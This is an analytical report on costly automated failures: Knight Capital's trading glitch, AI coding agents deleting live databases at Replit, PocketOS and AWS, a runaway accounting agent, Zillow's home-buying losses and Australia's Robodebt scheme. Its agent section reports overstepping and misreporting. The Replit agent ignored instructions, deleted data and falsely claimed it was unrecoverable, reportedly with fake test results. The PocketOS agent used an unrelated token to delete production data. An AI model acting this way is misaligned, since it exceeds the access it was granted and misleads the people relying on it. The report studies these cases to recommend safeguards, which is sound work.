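Part of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that buys this heavily raises the price it pays, then lowers the price it receives when it sells. Some other investors also got worse prices that morning, while others got better ones.

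Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival firm Getco helped rescue Knight and merged with it the following year.

### The market access rule and the missing limits

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure less than two years earlier. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, or looks like an error or a duplicate. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

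Knight had controls on orders entering SMARS but too few on orders leaving it. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault as soon as Power Peg exceeded a customer's order. Knight also had a cap on prices, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a limit of $2 million, but the software didn't block new orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the account growing at the start of trading. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

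A limit that blocked orders would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The table shows estimates of the loss under three limits, assuming Knight's positions grew at a steady $148 million a minute and it still lost 7% of their value.

| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
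| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $70 million |

The true losses would have differed somewhat. Orders already on their way to the exchanges could still have gone through after the limit took effect, adding to the loss. But smaller positions would have moved prices less, so Knight might have lost less than 7%. Even the loosest of these limits would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

A broker that sets its limits too low will block its customers' orders on busy days, when customers may most want to trade. Knight evidently knew how to build automatic limits, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

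The SEC thought, probably rightly, that a second technician could have prevented the failure by checking the servers, but such a check guards against only one kind of mistake. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. A firm-wide limit would have restricted losses from either mistake, and from others nobody had thought of.

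Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. Their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it didn't reveal which ones were missing. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had cost, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

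### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing what they want to a coding agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, and he wrote on SaaStr that it ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent could reach the live data because the app's test version and live version shared one database. Lemkin admits he had never considered this possibility. Programmers normally give each version its own database so that a mistake during testing can't affect customers, but many of Replit's users aren't programmers.

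The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). A less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up, in which case its false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent ignores instructions, which Replit had at first relied on it to follow.

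### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, is better documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company published detailed accounts. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

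The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a login failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and the volume held live data.

Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy.

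On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data from its disaster backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back. The lasting losses were therefore mainly the disruption to the rental firms and the staff time spent on repairs. Neither Railway nor PocketOS has published a figure for these losses.

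Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, but he concedes that the website didn't make the choice clear. As he describes them, the narrower tokens restrict which projects or environments a program can reach, but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the live data. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

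Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like aixbt's explanation of its lost cryptocurrency, this is weak evidence about why the agent acted. Both companies published the command, which is much better evidence.

### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered an interruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

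Amazon blamed a user's mistake in setting access controls and said the same mistake could have happened with any tool or with none. It said the interruption was brief and affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customers contacted it about the problem. If that account is accurate, the loss was probably small.

In its reply, Amazon didn't address whether Kiro decided to delete the environment, so both versions could be true. An engineer may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have made a bad decision. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which guards against mistakes by both people and agents.

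The newspaper also reported a second AWS incident involving AI. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened in another part of Amazon. This correction does little to show that AI tools were not involved.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. In one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Whoever removed it may have been correcting an error or trying to avoid embarrassment.

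Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the underlying cause was a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon explained that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information and that AI had not written faulty code. A person made that change and could have checked the information first, whereas the agent at PocketOS acted alone.

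### An accounting agent that spent $50,000

The security firm Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that the agent also disrupted business transactions. Mandiant doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the details.

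Each call cost about $3.30 on average, and the agent spent at least $830 a minute. A person making the same mistake would probably have stopped long before the 15,000th call. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have kept the bill to about $1,700, though the company would have had to raise the limit if the agent's normal work needed more calls.

Limiting calls is likely to work better than limiting spending, because bills arrive late. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS records a call to an AI model within minutes but may not show its cost until a day later. If the accounting agent ran on a similar service, an alert based on the bill would have arrived long after the money had been spent. Knight's monitoring screen also fell behind when trading was heaviest.

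Documented costs like this one are rare. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, an article by the security company Cyera, reports 137 incidents in which agents did real damage, about half of them deletions. But it gives both 10 and 19 as the number of cases of financial harm, so the count is at best a rough guide.

### Which controls would have worked

The table compares the five main cases. For AWS, the cause and duration are those the Financial Times reported.

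| Case | Immediate cause | Time | Recovery | Control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Old code on one server | 45 minutes | Knight closed its positions at a loss | Limit that blocks orders |
| Replit | Agent deleted data despite instructions | Not known | User restored the data | Separate live database |
| AWS | Agent deleted and rebuilt an environment | 13-hour interruption | Service resumed | Peer review, narrower access |
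| PocketOS | Agent used a token meant for another task | 9 seconds | Host restored the data days later | Delayed deletion, narrower token |
| Accounting agent | Agent repeated expensive calls | Under 1 hour | None reported | Limit on calls |

Losses at Knight and from the accounting agent grew every minute, as in the simple loss estimate at the start, so stopping them early would have saved most of the money. The PocketOS agent did all its damage with one command, so even a monitor that reacted within ten seconds would have been too late.

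When data is deleted, how much of the loss the owner can recover matters far more than how quickly the deletion is detected. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those requested by programs. If this rule had been in place in April, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within minutes of noticing it, and the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday.

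Delaying permanent deletion can also hinder a company that has to erase personal data quickly, and it adds storage costs. It doesn't protect against an agent that can also empty the bin, so only someone else should be able to delete data permanently. It also wouldn't help with a payment or a share trade, which takes effect at once and involves another party.

Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message. This would probably have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane would have refused a request to delete his live database. As with payments, it would work less well if confirmation requests were frequent, for example from an agent that deletes temporary files all day.

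### Human error or a new cause

Amazon argues, with good reason, that these are human errors in granting permission. A careless engineer or a badly written script could have deleted PocketOS's database with the same token, and Knight, which used no AI, lost far more than any of the agents' owners. In all three deletions, least privilege would have prevented the damage or made it less likely.

But the agent changes the risk more than this argument implies. Crane's token was far too powerful from the day he created it, but it would have done no harm in a script that only managed web addresses, because a script does only what its author wrote. The agent looked for a way round a failed login, found the token and used it for something nobody had requested. An unused permission that is fairly safe around ordinary software can become dangerous once an agent can find it.

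Abdelwahab writes that people usually know a live system matters more than a test system and tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent often keeps going and may make things worse. Knight's technicians also made things worse by trying to fix the problem, so people and agents differ here in degree. Developers' own agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026, which also suggests that agents will use access in ways their owners didn't intend.

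Everyone in this dispute has an interest in who gets blamed. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame its users' settings. Railway had to explain why its software ran the command, and Crane had to explain to his customers why he had left a powerful token in a file. But the facts that Crane and Railway agree on show that both causes were necessary at PocketOS, because the deletion would have failed with a narrower token, and nobody would have sent the command if the agent had asked for help.

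Nobody seems to have measured whether agents delete live data more often than human engineers given the same tasks and access. Engineers have destroyed databases for decades, and their employers don't usually announce it. Agents also do a great deal of work without incident, which is left out of news reports. The published cases are therefore evidence that agents can make such mistakes, but not that they make them more often than people do.

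Permissions are still the better place to start, because a company can change them today and test whether the change works. Instructions are a poor substitute, since Lemkin's agent and Crane's both broke explicit rules. But permissions alone would not have helped the company with the accounting agent. Judging by Mandiant's account, the agent was allowed to make all 15,000 of its calls, and only a limit on their number would have stopped it.

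## Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, began buying houses in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, made owners quick cash offers based on the company's price models, then repaired and resold the houses it bought. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". Zillow closed the service in November 2021, after agreeing to buy thousands of houses for more than it expected to resell them for.

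Unlike Knight's trading software, Zillow's pricing software used trained models, and the mistake grew over months rather than minutes. Zillow attributed the losses to its forecasts, but several employees blamed managers, who they said had raised offers above the models' estimates and the prices the company's analysts had suggested.

### How Zillow set its offers

The process began with the Zestimate, the value that Zillow's website shows for more than 100 million homes. *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises the next steps as Zillow's investors described them in a lawsuit. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate. Other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without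 an expert's adjustment. It inspected a house before buying it and deducted the cost of repairs.

Zillow planned to earn money mainly from fees and related services, not from rising house prices. It aimed to keep its return on each house within two percentage points of breaking even. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, said this depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead.

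### From rapid growth to closure

Barton wanted Zillow to buy 5,000 houses a month by 2024, but in the first three months of 2021 it bought only 1,856. House prices were rising faster than its models predicted, so its offers were too low to attract many owners. The houses it sold returned about 5.5%, far above the target range. Fortune (2022) reports that the booming market made Zillow more confident. But the high return was also a sign that the forecasts were too low.

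Zillow bought twice as many houses in the second quarter of 2021 as in the first. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped agreeing to new purchases and blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that it soon became clear Zillow had been overpaying.

On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its unsold houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on houses it had not yet finished buying. The table shows purchases and losses for the year.

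| Period in 2021 | Houses bought | Pre-tax loss of the home-buying business |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 5,661 | $118 million |
| July to September | 9,680 | $422 million |
| October to December | 8,594 | $342 million |

Zillow reported that the business lost $881 million in 2021 and a further $68 million in the first quarter of 2022. Bad prices account for only part of this, because the business also had overheads such as staff and interest. In the first half of 2021 it lost money even though its houses were selling at a gain. The write-down and the further losses Zillow expected on houses came to $544–569 million, a little over 60% of the 2021 loss.

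The October pause was slow to stop the losses because Zillow had already signed contracts for thousands of houses. It bought almost as many houses in the fourth quarter as in the third.

### Forecasts that missed in the same direction

Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors on the earnings call that house prices were still rising in the second half of 2021, but much more slowly. The slowdown was enough to cause losses because Zillow's offers depended on how fast it expected prices to rise.

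Suppose a company expects prices to rise 1.5% a month and plans to resell a $400,000 house after four months. If prices rise only 0.5% a month, the house will sell for about $16,500 less than expected. The company can lose money on the house even though the house has gained value.

Errors in forecasting the whole housing market are dangerous because they affect many houses at once. If a company buys 10,000 houses using a forecast that is 4% too high, all 10,000 estimates are too high, and buying more houses increases the loss. If it instead misjudges each house independently by a typical 5%, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out.

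Zillow's price forecasts were first too low and then too high. It earned a 5.8% return in the second quarter, when prices rose faster than expected, but forecast a loss of 5–7% per house for the fourth. Barton said the company had not thought such large errors were possible.

### Why the accepted offers are the bad ones

Owners tend to accept high offers and refuse low ones, which economists call adverse selection. An owner may know that the basement floods or that the view is unusually good, while the model may have no data on either.

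Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5% of the house's value. If owners know the true value and accept only offers above it, the average error among accepted offers is:

E[error | error > 0] = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × 5% = 4%

The company overpays by an average of $16,000 on a $400,000 house, even though its model has no bias. Halving the spread of the errors would halve the overpayment.

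Unlike the owners in this example, some real owners will take less than the full value in return for a quick, certain sale, and a careful company will offer less than its estimate. The table shows how these differences change the average overpayment when the other assumptions stay the same.

| Company offers | Owner's lowest acceptable price | Offers accepted | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
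| Its estimate | True value | 50% | $16,000 |
| 5% below its estimate | True value | 16% | $10,500 |
| Its estimate | 5% below true value | 84% | $5,800 |
| 5% below its estimate | 5% below true value | 50% | −$4,000 (a saving) |
| 7% above its estimate | True value | 92% | $31,300 |

A company can therefore protect itself by offering less, but it then buys fewer houses unless owners value the convenience. In this example, raising offers by 7% nearly doubles both the number of purchases and the overpayment on each one.

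Fees, repairs and holding costs also change the result. If owners take a 5% fee into account, it has the same effect as a 5% lower offer. If they ignore it, the company receives $20,000 to offset the $16,000 overpayment. The company can also profit from repairs that add more value than they cost. But it has to pay to keep the house until it sells. Employees quoted by Business Insider said this cost Zillow about $225 a day, which over three months would be about $20,000, as much as the fee.

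Zillow said that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, but that rate doesn't show how much it lost through selection. In the example, a company that lowered its offers until only a tenth of owners accepted would overpay by about $9,500. If its offers matched its estimates and owners accepted only the most generous tenth of them, it would overpay by about $35,000.

Selection also can't easily explain why Zillow's profits turned into losses, because owners were choosing whether to accept its offers in the profitable months too. Selection may have cost Zillow more if the fast-moving market made the model's errors larger, but Zillow hasn't published the data needed to check this.

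### Research on iBuyers and price estimates

Economists had found signs of adverse selection before Zillow's losses. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that iBuyers concentrated on markets where houses sold quickly and automated valuations were more accurate. It concluded that quick offers miss features that an algorithm can't easily capture, which exposes the buyer to adverse selection. This supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how much adverse selection cost Zillow in 2021.

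*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market* (2023) examines a different problem, which could have made Zillow too confident in its estimates. Developers usually test a price model by comparing its estimates with later sales. But buyers and sellers look at the Zestimate when they agree on a price. If the estimate is too high, the house may sell for too much, and the sale will seem to confirm the estimate. The model can also learn from that sale and overvalue the house next door.

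The paper uses updates to the Zestimate to measure how much people rely on the Zestimate. It finds that the algorithm's stated confidence fell abruptly in June 2021, when Zillow released a major update, and argues that the earlier version had been overconfident. Zillow said publicly that the update had made its estimates more accurate. Both could be true, since an update can improve a model's accuracy and also correct its overconfidence. However, the study is about published estimates and doesn't establish that overconfidence caused Zillow Offers to overpay.

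### The decision to raise offers

The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) gives the most detailed account of Zillow's pricing decisions. It draws on accounts from former employees and on reports in the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. According to the complaint, Zillow responded to its slow start in 2021 with a plan called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor, the largest iBuyer.

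Zillow's software allegedly began adding money to the prices its analysts had calculated. One of these additions could raise an offer by as much as 7%. A former employee estimated that the additions raised offers by 7–8% on average between May and July. Another remembered pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing the software add $75,000, which he could not change. He said that by September about 90% of offers included an addition. Staff complained that Zillow was paying too much, but managers left many complaints unanswered or told them that the model was working as intended.

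Zillow also allegedly made its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs, and then cut what it paid contractors. One contractor said Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting while Redfin, another iBuyer, paid $2.25. Contractors began to refuse jobs, so houses took longer to sell. If these allegations are true, Zillow partly caused the labour shortage that it blamed in October.

These claims come from people suing Zillow and from mostly unnamed employees, and no court has tested them. In December 2022 the district court let most of the case proceed, but at that stage it had to assume the allegations were true. A judge had set the trial for September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*), but in October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class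 action*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval.

Zillow's own statements support part of the account. Parker said on the earnings call that Zillow had decided to buy faster after its first-quarter results, when its forecasts were lagging behind rising prices. Some increase in offers was therefore reasonable.

It is also unclear how far the additions were a human decision. The employee who remembered the $75,000 addition believed that such additions reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of a house's value in 60 to 90 days, though he could give no specific basis for this. The other employee said that Zillow raised offers without changing its algorithms. The lawyers accused Zillow of misleading investors about its pricing, so they had a reason to emphasise managers overriding the model, while Zillow had a reason to emphasise an unpredictable market.

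### Opendoor and Offerpad in the same market

Opendoor and a smaller rival, Offerpad, also bought houses through the 2021 boom. Opendoor reported that it bought about 15,000 houses in the third quarter, over 50% more than Zillow, and had a net loss of about $57 million. Offerpad made a small profit for the year. So neither the slowdown nor buying on a large scale was enough on its own to cause losses as large as Zillow's.

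The comparison can't show what Zillow did wrong. Its rivals may have had better forecasts, cut their offers sooner or resold houses faster. They also bought in a different mix of cities, and their net losses include costs unrelated to house prices.

It also doesn't show that Opendoor had solved the forecasting problem. In 2022 mortgage rates rose sharply, house prices fell in many cities, and Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion. That loss supports Barton's view that the business was risky even for a company that had come through 2021 in better shape.

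### How much of the loss came from the model

The published evidence supports only rough estimates. Zillow had about 9,800 unsold houses at the end of September 2021 and bought 8,594 more by the end of the year. The write-down and the further expected losses average about $30,000 per house across both groups. The actual losses may have been slightly smaller. The Real Deal (2022) reports an average loss of about $25,000 per house sold, before interest, and Zillow (2022) told shareholders that sales were going better than it had projected.

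Adding 7% to a $400,000 offer raises it by $28,000, so the alleged additions were large enough to account for nearly all of the loss per house. Their effect would be smaller if part of each addition corrected an estimate that was too low. If three of the seven percentage points were justified, the other four would account for $16,000, a little over half of the loss.

The number of houses made an even bigger difference. If Zillow had kept buying 1,856 houses a quarter and lost $30,000 on each one bought in the second half of the year, it would have lost about $110 million instead of about $550 million. The decision to grow therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the losses on houses, even if the model caused the whole error on each one. This share can't be added to the estimate for the additions, because Zillow bought more houses partly by making higher offers.

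The model contributed to the losses by underestimating prices in the spring and failing to predict the slowdown, but the decision to scale up seems to have mattered more. Barton said Zillow could have fixed its forecasts in most markets. He closed the service because it needed to be much larger to make steady profits, and at 10 or 20 times the size, a similar error could have endangered the whole company.

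A limit on unsold houses, including those under contract, would have reduced the loss without requiring a better forecast. With a limit of 5,000 houses, a loss of $30,000 on each would have come to $150 million. But Zillow would have had to turn away owners during the boom and let Opendoor get further ahead, which Zillow's managers were trying to prevent.

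## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and demanded money when the two didn't match. The government miscalculated debts and billed the recipients for them, whereas Zillow and its investors bore most of the cost of Zillow's mistakes.

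The method was inaccurate, and the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis. Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it demanded about A$4,100 from each person and collected about A$2,000 from each person who paid.

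### How averaging created false debts

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software used a method called income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period (26 for a full year) and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

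Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and gets A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. For simplicity, assume a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit to A$175, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, even though the person owes nothing.

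The table applies the same rules to four people who all reported their earnings correctly. It subtracts apparent underpayments from apparent overpayments.

| Earnings | Fortnights on benefits | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight | All 26 | A$4,550 | A$4,550 | None |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Last 13 | A$7,800 | A$2,275 | A$5,525 |
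| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | All 26 | A$7,800 | A$4,550 | A$3,250 |
| A$400 and A$800 in alternate fortnights | All 26 | A$9,750 | A$9,750 | None |

Averaging harms people who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. In this example the benefit reaches zero at an income of A$1,350, so anything earned above that in a working fortnight doesn't reduce it further. Averaging moves those extra earnings into fortnights where they do reduce the benefit. It does not harm someone with a steady income, or the person in the last row, whose apparent overpayments and underpayments cancel out.

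Casual and seasonal workers were therefore at particular risk. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that students were too. Australia's tax year starts in July and its academic year starts early in the calendar year, so if a student left a job before starting a course, the scheme would spread the wages from that job over months of study.

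Averaging can still help to select records for checking. If an employer paid someone A$26,000 and the person reported no income all year, some income probably went unreported. But the average doesn't show when the person earned the money. In Deanna Amato's 2019 case, the Federal Court pointed out that the government already had her reported fortnightly income, which was evidence against its averages. The conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

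### Approval despite legal advice

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, came up with the scheme. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea. They replied that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice included a warning that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

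In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed to develop it on that basis. By 3 March the draft proposal for cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculating overpayments would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme, which went ahead without a change in the law.

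This account comes from the royal commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, which Beach quotes. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice seemed to have reversed. Morrison rejected the commission's criticism.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later examined the conduct of Morrison and five officials. NACC (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the cabinet submission was being prepared. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the commission made no finding of corruption against Morrison.

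### Why the errors lasted for years

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove that it exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. When the averaged income was higher than the reported income, the recipient had to explain the difference, which could mean finding old payslips from an employer that had since closed. Anyone who failed to explain it owed the amount the software had calculated, and the government collected the money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

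The reversed burden of proof also hid the mistakes. Someone who had lost their payslips would look the same in the department's records as someone who had concealed income, because neither had explained the discrepancy. The department could count both as successful detections.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) shows how often averaging went uncorrected. A class action against the government covered about 648,000 people. For roughly a third of them, the department had calculated debts from other information, such as payslips and bank statements. The other two-thirds had debts based on averaging. Some of them may have owed something, but averaging couldn't establish how much.

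Staff could have caught many of these errors. In the worked example, one phone call to the employer would have revealed that the job ended halfway through the year. But the royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the scheme's online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

The government also had a financial reason to continue, because dropping averaging would have left a gap in the budget. It had announced Robodebt in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The royal commission described a sense of pressure that spread down through the management of both departments.

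People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, cites the commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of income averaging. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

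The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that decisions at the tribunal's first level were private and that an appeal to the second level would have made them public. A further appeal could have led to a Federal Court ruling that the department would have had to follow in every case. Because the department accepted each defeat, it lost only individual debts and could keep applying the rule to other people.

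The 424 decisions amount to about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. Most people never took their case to the tribunal, a problem that also arises when health insurers refuse to pay for care. It is more likely that many didn't know they could win than that they accepted the decision.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she hadn't read a key tribunal decision or the 2014 legal advice. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports her saying that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, which is about 33 per person. But somebody had to carry out each decision against the department, and could have counted the ones that rejected averaging.

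Outside scrutiny failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled that investigation. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

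The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, when the problems had become clear. The scheme continued until November 2019, the month lawyers filed the class action.

### Whether officials knew it was unlawful

In the 2021 court decision, judge Bernard Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He said that in a choice between a blunder and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the blunder. He approved a settlement in which the government paid A$112 million on top of its promise to refund what it had collected.

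The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024, two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it was likely to cause. The government agreed to a second settlement before the court heard the appeal.

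Beach thought the claim was stronger for 2017 onward than for 2015, because the problems were apparent by the start of 2017. But he was deciding whether the settlement was fair, so no court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance.

The corruption findings are narrower still, because they concern whether two people, Withnell and Wilson, misled others on particular occasions. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that the other four people investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

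### Compensation and the total cost

Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. News reports such as The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* give the total redress as about A$2.4 billion. The government has paid or promised to pay less than that, because the total includes the full A$1.76 billion of withdrawn debts, more than half of which it never collected.

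| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money collected | A$751 million |
| 2021 settlement | A$112 million |
| Second settlement | Up to A$548.5 million |
| Total | Up to about A$1.41 billion |

The refunds only return money the government had wrongly taken, so its own loss is the other A$660 million or so, plus the cost of running the scheme, finding the unlawful debts and defending the lawsuits.

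People from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but may lead to a much larger payment, such as up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

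SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered, less than a fifth of the 648,000 covered by the class action in 2021. Not everyone in that group was eligible for money, but some eligible people probably didn't register. One objector told the court that many of those affected were vulnerable people who might not realise they had to register, which they hadn't needed to do for the first settlement. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

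The worst harm linked to Robodebt was loss of life, which money can't repair. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the commission linked the scheme to at least three known suicides. The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt demand contributed materially to the death.

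### Similar failures in Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for managing unemployment benefits. When its records didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer satisfactorily, it could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. Penalties could reach four times the supposed overpayment. According to lawsuits against the state, MiDAS also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's wages.

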